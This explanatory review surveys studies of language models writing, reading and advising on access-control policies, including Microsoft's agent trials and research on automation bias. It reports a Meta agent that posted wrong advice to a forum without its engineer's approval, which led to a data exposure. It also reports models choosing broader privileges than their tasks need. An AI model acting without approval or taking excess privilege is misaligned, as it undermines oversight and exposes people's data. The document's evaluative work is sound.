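Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested frontier models in September 2026. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write policies in Cedar, a policy language that AWS developed, from 375 written sets of requirements. Each set came with a schema, which lists the kinds of users, resources and actions a policy can mention. The models had one attempt at each policy and got no feedback.

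A program then compared each policy with a plan that the models hadn't seen. The plan contained three kinds of check:

- A ceiling check fails if the policy allows anything beyond a stated limit.
- A floor check fails if the policy denies anything in a stated set of requests.
- A liveness check fails if the policy allows no request at all of a certain kind, which would make that part of the work impossible.

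| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that are valid Cedar | 97.87% | 100% |
| Checks passed, averaged over the tasks | 71.10% | 73.12% |
| Policies that pass every check | 33.60% | 30.67% |

GPT-6 Astra got 126 of the 375 policies right. Eight were invalid, so they would have failed to load. The other 241 would have loaded but produced wrong decisions. Claude Opus 5 passed more of the individual checks but got fewer whole policies right.

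One of the requirements lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. An obvious way to write the exception is to add a second rule that lets managers on the corporate network issue payments. But that rule has no business-hours limit, so those managers can now issue payments at midnight. The mistake is hard to spot by reading because each rule looks sensible.

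The test could make the models look worse than they would be in use. Zhou and colleagues generated the requirements from templates that deliberately combine limits and exceptions, and a model (GPT-5.5) turned them into prose, so some sentences may have a second reasonable reading that would be scored as wrong. An agent in a real product could also run a checker and try again. The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on policies from the same templates, and it got 46.93% of the test policies right. Some of the frontier models' errors may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the test's wording, although the trained model still failed more than half the time.

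In another way the test was easier than real work, because the models received a written statement of everything the policy had to do, which hardly any organisation has. The main results also don't separate failed ceilings from failed floors, so they don't show how often the models granted too much access.

### Why most requests can be right and most policies wrong

A policy covers many requests, and one bad decision makes the whole policy wrong. If a model gets each request right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* requests right with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 92% accuracy per request, the model would get about 43% of ten-request policies entirely right, and about 8% of thirty-request policies.

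Real errors aren't independent, and Hall and colleagues provide data on how much this helps. In December 2025 they tested models on 282 faulty AWS policies that users had posted on AWS's help forum. For each policy, they generated between 10 and 50 requests, marked as ones the repaired policy must allow or must deny. The model had up to five attempts at a repair. In one version it saw only the policy and the requests. In the other it also got a fault localisation report, in which a solver had worked out which rule caused each wrong decision. The main results come from CodeLlama-7B, a small open model:

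| Requests per policy | Requests right, with report | Policies fully repaired, with report | Requests right, without | Policies fully repaired, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.21% | 84.0% | 77.66% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 90.69% | 60.3% | 83.40% | 52.8% |
| 30 | 92.29% | 54.3% | 75.63% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 66.28% | 2.5% | 62.44% | 0% |

In the 30-request setting with the report, the model's policies decided 92.29% of requests correctly, but nearly half of the policies had at least one error. The errors were clustered, with an average of about five wrong decisions in each policy that had any. If the errors had been independent, about 91% of the policies would have had at least one.

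Even "fully repaired" only means that a policy decides the listed requests correctly. In a separate experiment, Hall and colleagues tested the repaired policies on similar requests the model hadn't seen, and the policies repaired with the report decided 84.9% of them correctly. A live policy may have to decide thousands of different requests, so the percentage it decides correctly is a poor guide to whether the policy is safe to approve.

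CodeLlama-7B is obsolete, and the drop at 50 requests may mostly reflect how little a small model can process at once. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since three other small models fully repaired between 6.7% and 13.8% of the policies at 30 requests, compared with 54.3% for CodeLlama. The effect of the report is a more durable finding. Adding it raised full repairs from 48.2% to 84.0% at 10 requests with the same model. Better log messages had a similar effect on human administrators.

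### How much depends on what the model knows

In early 2025, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers tested three ways of describing to GPT-4 the access they wanted. They first gave it 100 lists, each with 35 to 180 specific requests to allow or deny. All the policies GPT-4 wrote from these lists were valid, and on average they decided 83.82% of the listed requests correctly.

The researchers then had a software engineer describe 47 existing policies in ordinary sentences, such as one saying that Alice's requests to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed. Most of the policies GPT-4 wrote from these descriptions allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied some that the originals allowed. The researchers attributed this to imprecise descriptions, which led to overly broad policies. When the engineer rewrote each description in a rigid form, with a line such as `ALLOW user:alice READ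 bucket:public-bucket/`, GPT-4's policies were much closer to the originals in most cases. But a line like that is already close to a policy, so the engineer had done much of the translation.

All three tests so far come from one research group at Stevens Institute of Technology. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst provide some independent evidence. They collected 228 software projects from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write each project's access policy from its code, comments and documentation, without showing them the developers' own policy. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2, used the same material to write test requests and the expected answer to each.

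After a repair step for invalid text, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid. How often their decisions matched the expected answers depended mainly on the policy language:

| Policy language | Decisions that matched | Test requests that depend on many conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA, which derives access from relationships such as ownership | 98.2% to 99.6% | Fewer than 3% need more than three |
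| Cedar | 82.0% to 86.5% | 36.6% need six or more |
| Rego, a general language for rules | 76.3% to 80.2% | 35.8% need six or more |

Models did very well when a decision depended on one fact, such as who owns a document, and noticeably worse when it depended on several. The Cedar figures are for single decisions and the much lower ones in *RAISE* are for whole policies, so they don't contradict each other.

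On 12 of the Cedar projects, the experiment also varied what DeepSeek could read. Its policies matched 91.9% of the expected answers when it had the code, comments and documentation, 63.8% with code alone, and 57.9% with documentation alone. The model mostly failed by leaving rules out. Cedar denies whatever no rule allows, so many of those errors probably denied access that should have been allowed. An agent that can read an account's policies but not the software that uses them has similarly incomplete information.

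Two people checked 390 of the test requests by hand and found between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct, depending on the language. But the tests can contain the same mistakes as the policies, because models derived both from the same evidence. In a photo-sharing project, the developers' rule let one named user view a public album. The models' policy let any signed-in user view it, and the policy's decisions matched every expected answer in the tests. Mostofa and colleagues treat the broader rule as an improvement, and they may be right, since the album has "public" in its name. But if the developers meant to allow only that user, the policy granted too much access and the tests failed to detect it.

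In the same work, between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed their language's validator. A validator checks a policy's form, not whether it grants the right access, so these figures don't measure how often people grant the wrong access. The policy files of one popular monitoring platform, for example, failed only because a small configuration file was missing.

### The errors models make

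Hall and colleagues examined CodeLlama's failures and found missing Deny rules, missing conditions, and users that the model had made up. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe two subtler ways for a policy to drift from its description, with invented examples. Together with the errors above, they make a fairly long list:

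| Error | Example | Likely result | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Deny rule | A rewrite keeps the Allow rules and loses the rule that blocked one action | Over-grant | Hall and colleagues |
| Missing condition | A rule limited to certain network addresses now applies everywhere | Over-grant | Hall and colleagues |
| Invented principal | The rule names a made-up account in place of the real user | Under-grant for the user, possible over-grant to others | Hall and colleagues |
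| Pattern too wide | `project-*` in place of `project-data/*` | Over-grant | Vatsa, Hall and Eiers |
| Examples stretched into a rule | A request for the log and backup buckets becomes access to any bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name | Over-grant | Vatsa, Hall and Eiers |
| Misplaced exception | An exception for the office network also lifts the limit on hours | Over-grant | Zhou and colleagues |
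| Missing Allow rule | The model never saw the document that describes the rule | Under-grant | Mostofa and colleagues |
| Invalid text | The output isn't readable as a policy | No change, because the system rejects it | Hall and colleagues |

Most of the errors listed in the table are over-grants, but nobody has counted how often each error happens, so the table doesn't show that models over-grant more often than they under-grant. Some of CodeLlama's repairs were too cautious and used no wildcards. Its seven full repairs at 50 requests listed the permitted requests one by one.

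Current models have nearly eliminated invalid text, which was the least dangerous error because an administrator finds out about it straight away. Policies with the other errors still load and run.

### Whether models understand the policies they read

An agent that reviews existing access has to read policies as well as write them. In October 2025, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested how well models read 587 AWS policies. They had each model explain a policy in plain language, then start afresh and rebuild the policy from its own explanation. A solver checked whether the two policies allowed the same requests. Each model also saw a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, and had to predict whether each request would be allowed.

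Most reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, rebuilt between 86.4% and 93.7% of the policies correctly. Older models that don't reason this way rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8% correctly. The exception among the reasoning models was a Claude model, which gave consistent explanations but often rebuilt policies that differed from the originals. The lowest score among the reasoning models was 36.0%.

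The same reasoning models predicted only 59.1% to 67.9% of the individual decisions correctly, when guessing would get 50%. This is surprising given their rebuilding scores. One possible explanation is that a model can describe a policy line by line and translate the description back without working out how the lines interact. A model has to work that out to predict a decision or to tell an administrator what a proposed change will do.

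The 587 policies are variations on 41 originals from user forums, so they provide narrower evidence than 587 independent policies would. The best model in the test, Grok 3, is well out of date, and newer models may predict decisions much better. An agent doesn't need to predict decisions if it can run a program that calculates them.

People don't read policies reliably either. In the same study, 41 students and software engineers compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 16 recognised that the new version removed no access, and 18 that it added none. With a summary from the researchers' tool, those numbers rose to 38 and 39. The tool calculates the allowed requests exactly, has a model simplify the result, and checks that the simplified version still matches. Everyone saw the policies without the tool first, so practice may explain a little of the gain.

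### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers draw the broader conclusion from these results that organisations can't rely on language models to write correct policies. They argue that if an administrator has a complete and unambiguous specification of the access needed, ordinary software can turn it into a policy without a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, the model has to interpret it, and there is nothing to verify the interpretation against. They call this the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox.

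The argument leaves out the many cases where a specification is partial. An administrator who can't list everything a program needs may still be certain that it must never make data public, or that it must be able to read one particular folder. Software can check a policy against requirements like these, even though they're far too incomplete to generate one.

Such a check is more useful when its limits are tighter. Let *F* be the floor, the requests that the administrator is sure the policy must allow, and let *C* be the ceiling, all the requests that it may allow. A policy that passes both checks contains all of *F* and lies inside *C*. If the administrator is right, the true need *N* does too, so every over-grant and every under-grant must fall in the gap, *C* minus *F*.

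For the program that summarises the `reports` bucket, the floor is reading the bucket's current files, and the ceiling is reading everything in it, including older versions. A policy that passes both checks can be wrong about the older versions, but it can't let the program delete files or open another bucket. Checking only for "no public access" would let through many more wrong policies, including one that shows the payroll files to every employee and one that denies all access.

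A model isn't needed to write an access policy when the least access the policy must allow (the floor) is the same as the most it may allow (the ceiling). *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model breaks a requirements document into small statements, which a reviewer approves one at a time. The system calculates floors and ceilings from the approved statements, and a model then writes a policy and revises it until it satisfies them. As the paper notes, simply joining the floors together would also produce a policy that satisfies them. A model is still useful for writing the policy when somebody supplies the limits separately and the floors alone don't satisfy them, but its main contribution is helping people state what they want beforehand.

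On 200 cases where the researchers had a correct policy for comparison, *AutoCedar*'s policy allowed exactly the same requests in 178 (89.0%). When the same model wrote the policy directly, it matched in 132 (66.0%). The researchers also tested both methods on 316 requests based on requirements documents from healthcare, education and conference management. *AutoCedar* decided 268 of them correctly, and direct writing got 109 right. Most of the direct method's failures on these requests were wrong decisions, and the rest were requests that its schema could not express.

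The 66.0% exact-match score is about twice what frontier models scored in *RAISE*, even though an exact match is a stricter standard than passing a set of checks. The tasks behind the 66.0% were presumably easier, which is a good reason not to quote any of these percentages as models' general accuracy.

A reviewer can still approve a wrong statement, which makes everything built on it wrong too. In one example, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. A statement that gives access to anyone whose role is "band member" sounds right, but it also lets in the members of every other band on the site. Later checks would not catch the mistake, because it is now part of the limits.

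### Judging requests for phone users

Some agents will mostly judge other people's requests. The largest comparison of models with people on this task concerns smartphone permissions. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people to describe their attitude to privacy and then decide whether well-known apps could use things like their camera or location. They made 14,682 decisions in total. GPT-4o made the same decision as the person 66.49% of the time without seeing their description and 70.42% of the time with it.

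The researchers then showed participants some of the model's decisions with its reasons. When participants had disagreed with the model about whether to allow access, they now preferred its answer in 48.61% of cases. Groschupp and colleagues counted these changes of mind as successes for the model. For permission requests with no described situation, for example, they took the initial 70.98% agreement and added 54.87% of the remaining 29.02%, which gave an adjusted success rate of 86.90%. The adjusted rates ranged from 79% to 99% across all task types.

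The top figure covers six easy situations, such as an app asking for the camera when the user wants to take a picture, and is based on the researchers' own view of the right answer rather than users' feedback. The lower figures do rely on that feedback, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish a correct explanation from a persuasive one.

Little of this applies to companies. Phone owners decide about their own data, so a model that matches their preferences is arguably right by definition. An employee who asks for access to a payroll system doesn't decide what the job needs. The models also had knowledge of the apps, most of which have over 100 million downloads, but the researchers warn that models may lack such knowledge of a company's internal systems. Finally, an access control change can affect thousands of requests, while a phone permission is a single yes or no.

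In six situations, the app had no good reason to ask for access. GPT-5 refused all six times, but Grok 3 and a DeepSeek model each granted three, sometimes because the request sounded plausible. For instance, it seemed natural for a booking app to know the user's location because it is a location-based service. This weakness probably does apply to employees' access requests, since they usually come with a plausible reason too.

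### What models choose for themselves

Agents also need permissions of their own, and they often choose more than they need. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on email, online shopping and file tasks. In the first part, the model chose one of 20 skills, which are written instructions for a type of work, including its limits. In the second, it received a suitable skill and chose tools to carry out the task. Broader skills and tools could often do the same job as narrower ones.

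The models failed between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time when choosing a skill, and between 45.2% and 66.6% when choosing tools. In nearly all the failures, the model chose an option with more privileges than the task needed. The rest were empty or unreadable answers. When a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details, the failure rate rose to between 75.0% and 97.8%.

The percentages Li and colleagues report imply that models chose too little privilege in 17% to 29% of tool choices, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that models always err towards more privilege and never towards less. The paper labels these choices separately and doesn't count them as failures. Its test for tools is strict, because it counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, even a harmless one. The prompts didn't include an instruction to use the least privilege,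 as a company's prompts presumably would.

These results cover access that a model takes for its own task, so they don't measure how often it errs when advising on other people's access. A broad tool can make the model's own task easier, but it doesn't get that benefit from giving somebody else broad access. The habit of choosing broad access could still carry over, since `s3:*` is easier to write than a precise list, but *FORTIS* doesn't test this. AuthBench is a closer comparison because it has models work out which permissions a task will need before the task starts. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that frontier models on AuthBench both withheld access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't.

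Training can reduce how often models use more authority than a task requires. Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with a penalty for doing so. On 500 other tasks, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These results are from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the models from the other two training runs completed about 86% safely, compared with 97.63% for the best one.

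## Whether administrators make fewer errors with an agent's advice

Test scores for models working alone can't show whether administrators make fewer errors with an agent's advice, because that also depends on whether they follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. A model that gets only a third of its policies right could still help an administrator who rejects the wrong ones. Measuring the effect takes an experiment in which two groups of administrators do the same work and only one group has the agent. Microsoft published one in November 2025 on its Conditional Access optimization agent, which reviews an organisation's sign-in rules. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated it independently.

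### How the trial worked

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, recruited 162 identity administrators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Of these, 129 reported more than three years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned 79 to work with the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them.

Both groups signed in to a real Entra system that the researchers had filled with invented users, groups and policies, on the scale of a small organisation. They could read the settings but not change them, and they entered their answers in an online survey. Everyone could also search the web and use other AI tools. The trial therefore compared the agent with whatever a freelancer would otherwise use, which for some was probably a general chatbot.

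Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. The researchers ranked participants on each, multiplied the two rankings, and paid $85 to the top tenth, $70 and $55 to the next two tenths, and $35 to everyone else who finished in good faith. They also paid participants $15 for turning up.

The four tasks match the agent's main functions, and each was worth up to one point:

- Merging policies: participants had to find two similar policies to combine, give a reason, and describe the merged policy. They got half a point for each of the two policies they got right.
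- Finding missing baselines: participants received a list of standard sign-in rules and had to work out which ones the organisation lacked. The rules follow Zero Trust, an approach in which a system checks every request and doesn't trust anyone just for being on the company network.
- Planning a rollout: one missing rule blocks outdated sign-in methods. Participants had to choose which groups of users should get it in each of the first four phases, and a language model graded their plans.
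- Adding new users: participants had to find new users whom the existing policies didn't cover and add them to the right policy. They got the full point for the right policy and at least half of the right users, and otherwise nothing.

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with it | Gain the researchers report | Fall in points missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | 51% | 29% |
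| Finding missing baselines | 0.15 | 0.46 | 204% | 36% |
| Planning a rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | 18% | 46% |
| Adding new users | 0.49 | 0.76 | 54% | 53% |
| Total (of 4) | 1.80 | 2.66 | 48% | 39% |

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the agent. If the agent had no effect, a gap as large as the one in total scores would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. The evidence is weakest for merging, where the chance is about 3 in 100. The reported gain on that task is also adjusted for experience, which affected scores and wasn't perfectly balanced between the groups. The unadjusted averages give a gain of 36%.

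The group with the agent also finished sooner, averaging about 40 minutes against 62, or 35% less time. The researchers report a 43% saving because they compared the agent group's time with an estimate of how long the other group would have needed to reach the same score. They fitted a straight line to the other group's times and scores and extended it to that score, which gives about 71 minutes.

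### Why 48% more accurate is 39% fewer points missed

When Microsoft promoted the trial at its Ignite conference, it told customers that administrators with the agent had worked "43% faster and with 48% more accuracy". The 48% is the increase in points won, from 1.80 to 2.66. Points missed fell by 39%, from 2.20 to 1.34, which is less than the halving of mistakes that a reader could easily infer from Microsoft's claim. Administrators with the agent still missed a third of the available points.

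The choice of measure matters more for single tasks. A percentage gain in points won looks very large when the starting score is close to zero, as it was for missing baselines. Ranked by the reduction in points missed, that task comes third of the four, and the rollout task moves from last to second. An organisation that deployed the agent mainly to find missing baselines because of the 204% gain would be choosing the task on which administrators with the agent scored lowest.

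The missing-baselines task used an F1 score, which combines two kinds of mistake in one number, so points lost on it aren't a count of errors either. If an administrator correctly names *C* missing rules, wrongly names *W* that are already in place, and overlooks *M*, the score is 2*C* / (2*C* + *W* + *M*). Suppose the organisation lacks six rules. An administrator who names two of them and nothing else scores 0.5 and leaves four gaps open. One who names four of them, along with six rules already in place, also scores 0.5, but leaves two gaps open and adds six unnecessary policies. The researchers published only the combined score, so readers can't tell which kind of mistake the agent reduced.

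The other scores have similar problems. An administrator could leave almost half of the new users unprotected and still get the full point for that task. For merging, the researchers describe points for choosing the two policies, but none for whether the merged policy treats sign-ins as the original pair did. A merge is most likely to go wrong by changing how sign-ins are treated, since the agent may combine policies that aren't identical.

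A blank answer and a dangerous one can also both score zero, but they have very different effects in a live system, because an administrator who does nothing leaves the existing rules unchanged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 administrators fail a task without an agent, 40 because they give up and 10 because they propose a harmful change. With an agent, only 25 fail, but all 25 do so by accepting a harmful suggestion. The failure rate has halved, yet harmful changes have risen from 10 to 25. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but it couldn't have been detected from the scores.

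### What the design leaves open

All three researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the agent and supplied the standard they used to judge the answers. The agent recommends introducing a policy in five phases, starting with small, low-risk groups and then expanding. This is a sensible approach, but the grading instructions for the rollout task reward almost exactly that plan, so participants could score well on the task by copying the agent's advice.

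It is also unclear how Bono and colleagues graded that task. Their main text gives 20% of the marks for the participant's reasons and 5% for safety and the ability to undo the change. The grading instructions in their appendix include neither category and divide all the marks between valid group names and sensible phases. The researchers also don't report checking the language model's grades against a person's.

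The payment scheme may have widened the gap between the groups. It rewarded speed as much as accuracy, so it was rational to give up quickly on a task that seemed too difficult, and the researchers had expected that some people might do this. Administrators without the agent spent only about four and a half minutes on the missing baselines, the task they did worst on. An employee responsible for a company's sign-in rules would presumably take longer and might score well above 0.15. But real employees are often busy with other things, so the direction of the bias isn't certain.

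The simulated organisation's small size probably limited how much the agent could help. With few policies to compare, people could spot overlaps on their own, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the modest effect on merging. A company with hundreds of policies might benefit more, but it would also have more exceptions made for historical reasons, which neither the agent nor a freelancer would know about.

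A more serious omission is the agent's own score. Administrators who had its suggestions averaged 0.46 on missing baselines, which has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have overlooked many of the gaps, and the administrators did about as well as its advice allowed. It may instead have listed the gaps nearly perfectly, and the administrators misread or ignored the list. In the first case Microsoft needs a better agent. In the second the administrators introduced most of the errors, and more human judgement would make the results worse. The researchers say they evaluate the agent in live operation by the same method they used to grade the merging task, so they should have been able to compare the agent with the administrators on at least that task.

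They also acknowledge that they didn't measure over-reliance, meaning how often people accept a suggestion because the agent made it. Measuring it would have required some wrong suggestions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) planted wrong verdicts in a related trial of an agent that sorts suspicious emails. Bono found that analysts who saw these verdicts missed more of the malicious emails the agent had called harmless.

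### Sign-in gaps and excess entitlements

A missing sign-in rule is a kind of over-grant, but it affects only how people sign in. An accountant who moved to marketing three years ago and still has access to the payroll files can open them after a secure sign-in. None of the four tasks asked participants to find access like this, narrow a wildcard permission, or decide how much access a blocked program needs.

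Three of the tasks involved extending protection to more people, which mostly risks under-grants, such as locking out staff whose old email program can't use newer sign-in methods. The rollout task gave credit for limiting this disruption. The trial gives almost no evidence on whether an agent would reduce the over-grants that administrators make when someone complains about a denial. Shen and colleagues counted insecure fixes in their 2023 trials, but they were testing better log messages and Multiview, a tool without a language model.

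### The earlier trial of a chat assistant

Microsoft had run a similar experiment the year before on Security Copilot, a chat assistant that answers administrators' questions about users, devices and policies. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, analyzed results from 181 Upwork freelancers, about half of whom had the assistant. Those with the assistant scored an average of 6.97 out of 11, compared with 5.18 for the control group, so they missed 31% fewer points. When asked afterwards, 25% of the control group said they had used another AI tool, usually ChatGPT.

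Three of the 11 points were for investigating sign-in problems, including a question about which Conditional Access policies had blocked which users. The average on this part rose from 1.23 to 1.80. Diagnosing a denial is the first step in fixing it safely, so this result is arguably closer to the usual over-granting problem than anything in the 2025 trial. But participants only had to explain the failures, not propose a fix, so Bono and Xu couldn't observe whether a better diagnosis led to a narrower change.

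The assistant helped least with four multiple-choice questions about how particular device settings affect users and security. Scores rose from 1.80 to 2.01 out of 4, which could easily be chance, and people took longer with the assistant. When participants described a policy's effects in their own words, their average score rose from 0.18 to 0.69 out of 1. A language model graded those answers by the share of key facts they contained. The researchers mention no deduction for false statements, so a long answer with several mistakes could have scored well. Someone deciding whether to approve a change has to know what a specific setting will do, and the multiple-choice questions probably tested that more directly than the written descriptions did.

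All participants who had the assistant agreed that it improved the quality of their work. It saved them about 18 minutes on average, but 64.5% of them thought it had saved more than 20 minutes, and 41.9% thought more than 30. An organisation that asks its administrators how useful an agent is should expect them to overstate its usefulness.

Bono and Xu ended by calling for field experiments, since no laboratory can fully reproduce live operations. The 2025 trial was another laboratory study.

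### What Microsoft has published from live use

After the Conditional Access agent's general release, Microsoft reported that the agent was finding an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month, and that 73% of the customers using it had made "meaningful improvements" to their security.

The first number counts all the agent's suggestions, right or wrong, so a looser definition of a gap would raise it. For example, Microsoft says in its documentation that the agent may suggest covering guest accounts with unnecessary policies unless an administrator tells it to exclude those accounts. The second number has no comparison group, and many customers who buy a security product would have improved their settings that year anyway. Neither number measures how many suggestions administrators rejected or later had to reverse, or how many people lost access they needed.

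The remaining evidence is opinion. Microsoft's release announcement quoted pleased customers, one of whom said that producing recommendations like the agent's used to take weeks of manual review. Redmond (2025), in *Entra Agents are Promising but Could do More*, argued that agents are worth having only if they do more than a skilled administrator can, and that Microsoft's did not yet do so. He wrote this shortly before the trial came out, and its results don't really contradict him. The agent improved the average score of a group of freelancers, which is possible even if the best of them gained nothing. The average is the more relevant comparison for a company without a skilled administrator.

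### The access review agent that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft's Access Review Agent would have been a better test of advice on excess entitlements, because it recommended whether people should keep the access they had. Microsoft introduced it to fix reviews in which managers face long lists with little context and approve everything. It never left public preview. Microsoft scheduled its removal for 27 March 2026, citing customer feedback, and said it would apply what it had learned to the ordinary access review process.

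Microsoft didn't explain what the customers had disliked. It could have been poor advice, the cost, or having to work through a chat in Teams. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent's advice was accurate, and no trial of the agent seems to have been published.

A fixed scoring formula, not the language model, decided what this product recommended. It used signals such as whether the person had signed in recently, had left the organisation or changed jobs, or had little in common with others who held the same access. The last signal is close to the comparison with colleagues that Baaz relied on. The model then turned the signals into a written explanation and answered the reviewer's questions. Microsoft warned that the agent's recommendation could differ from the one on Microsoft's own review pages for the same decision.

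The agent also handled only the simpler reviews, which covered groups, applications and access packages and involved up to 35 decisions. It didn't support reviews of administrative roles in Entra or of roles that control cloud resources, where a wrong approval can do the most damage.

Organisations can still gather some evidence of their own. Microsoft lets administrators ask Security Copilot where reviewers overrode AI recommendations in access reviews. An override shows only that the reviewer and the system disagreed, so the organisation would have to investigate a sample of overrides to find out which was right.

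Microsoft has meanwhile extended this kind of advice to new products. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of AI-based recommendations that suggest the least-privileged role for a user's task, which addresses over-granting much more directly than sign-in rules do. Microsoft (2026) also has a new Identity Risk Reduction Agent in public preview, which looks for users whom attackers have targeted and recommends sign-in policies to protect them. An administrator must approve each recommendation, and the new policies start in report-only mode. Neither product appears to have had a published trial yet, and the 2025 results can't replace one because they come from an earlier agent and different tasks.

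## What happens when the agent's advice is wrong

Microsoft's 2025 trial didn't measure how often administrators accept an agent's bad advice or what happens when they do. In a well-reported incident at Meta in March 2026, one person did accept such advice. Experiments in other fields have measured how often people follow wrong advice from a machine, but none involved permissions.

### The Meta incident

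A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could see company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) dates the incident to 18 March, but that may be when the news broke, because the first reports place it in the previous week.

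The agent probably gave advice and a person changed the access. In the detailed accounts, the agent's only unapproved action was posting the answer, and Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that it did nothing else. Some retellings suggest that the agent changed the access itself. *Meta grapples with rogue AI after massive internal data leak* says that it "took unauthorized actions", and an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), says that it "acted without approval". The confusion probably goes back to The Information's opening sentence, which also refers to the agent "taking action without approval".

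The public accounts don't give the question, the advice or the change the employee made. If the question wasn't about permissions, the employee may not have realised that the change would affect who could see what. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report named further, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach, so the bad advice may not have been enough to cause it. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data, and a source told The Information that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

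### Whether a human could have given the same advice

Meta's defence was that a human could have posted the same wrong answer. People do give terrible advice on forums, such as the popular answer that recommended turning off Apache's access control. But trust in an agent should depend on how often it gives such advice compared with a colleague, and one incident can't establish either rate. Meta hasn't published how many of the agent's answers its staff have followed safely.

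The Verge replied that a human might have tested the answer or thought about it more before sharing it. The agent also posted before the engineer who had consulted it could judge whether the answer was fit to post. The engineer might have posted it anyway, but no one else was in a position to review it first. The agent evidently had permission to post on the forum, which was more access than it needed if its job was only to advise the engineer.

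Clayton also pointed out that the answer carried a disclaimer and that the employee knew it came from a bot. The breach wouldn't have happened, Clayton said, if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Clayton is probably right, but that is a lot to expect of the employee. Engadget reports that the person who followed the advice was the one who had asked the question, and people ask questions because they don't know better. A disclaimer warns them that an answer may be wrong without helping them find the mistake.

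Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach". An agent that can only give advice can't change permissions directly, but whoever follows its advice does so with their own permissions.

### Two kinds of over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that result from it: commission errors, in which a person acts on bad advice, as the Meta employee did, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the tool didn't flag.

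Omission errors are easy to make in access reviews. If an agent marks five of a team's 200 permissions as risky, a busy manager may confirm the other 195 without reading them. Microsoft's Conditional Access agent covers at most 300 users in each run, so in a larger company, a user with no warning may simply not have been checked yet.

An agent that stays silent when unsure would give bad advice less often, but people may misread its silence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital clinicians, found that withholding doubtful predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led clinicians to miss more problems.

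### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reports a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures so that they could control the mistakes. Each worker judged ten figures, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which were wrong.

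The workers caught 82% of the typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers and so accepted more wrong ones. The Safety Report repeats this finding but leaves out that they also rejected fewer correct figures, and that their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. All the workers saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made without them.

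*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

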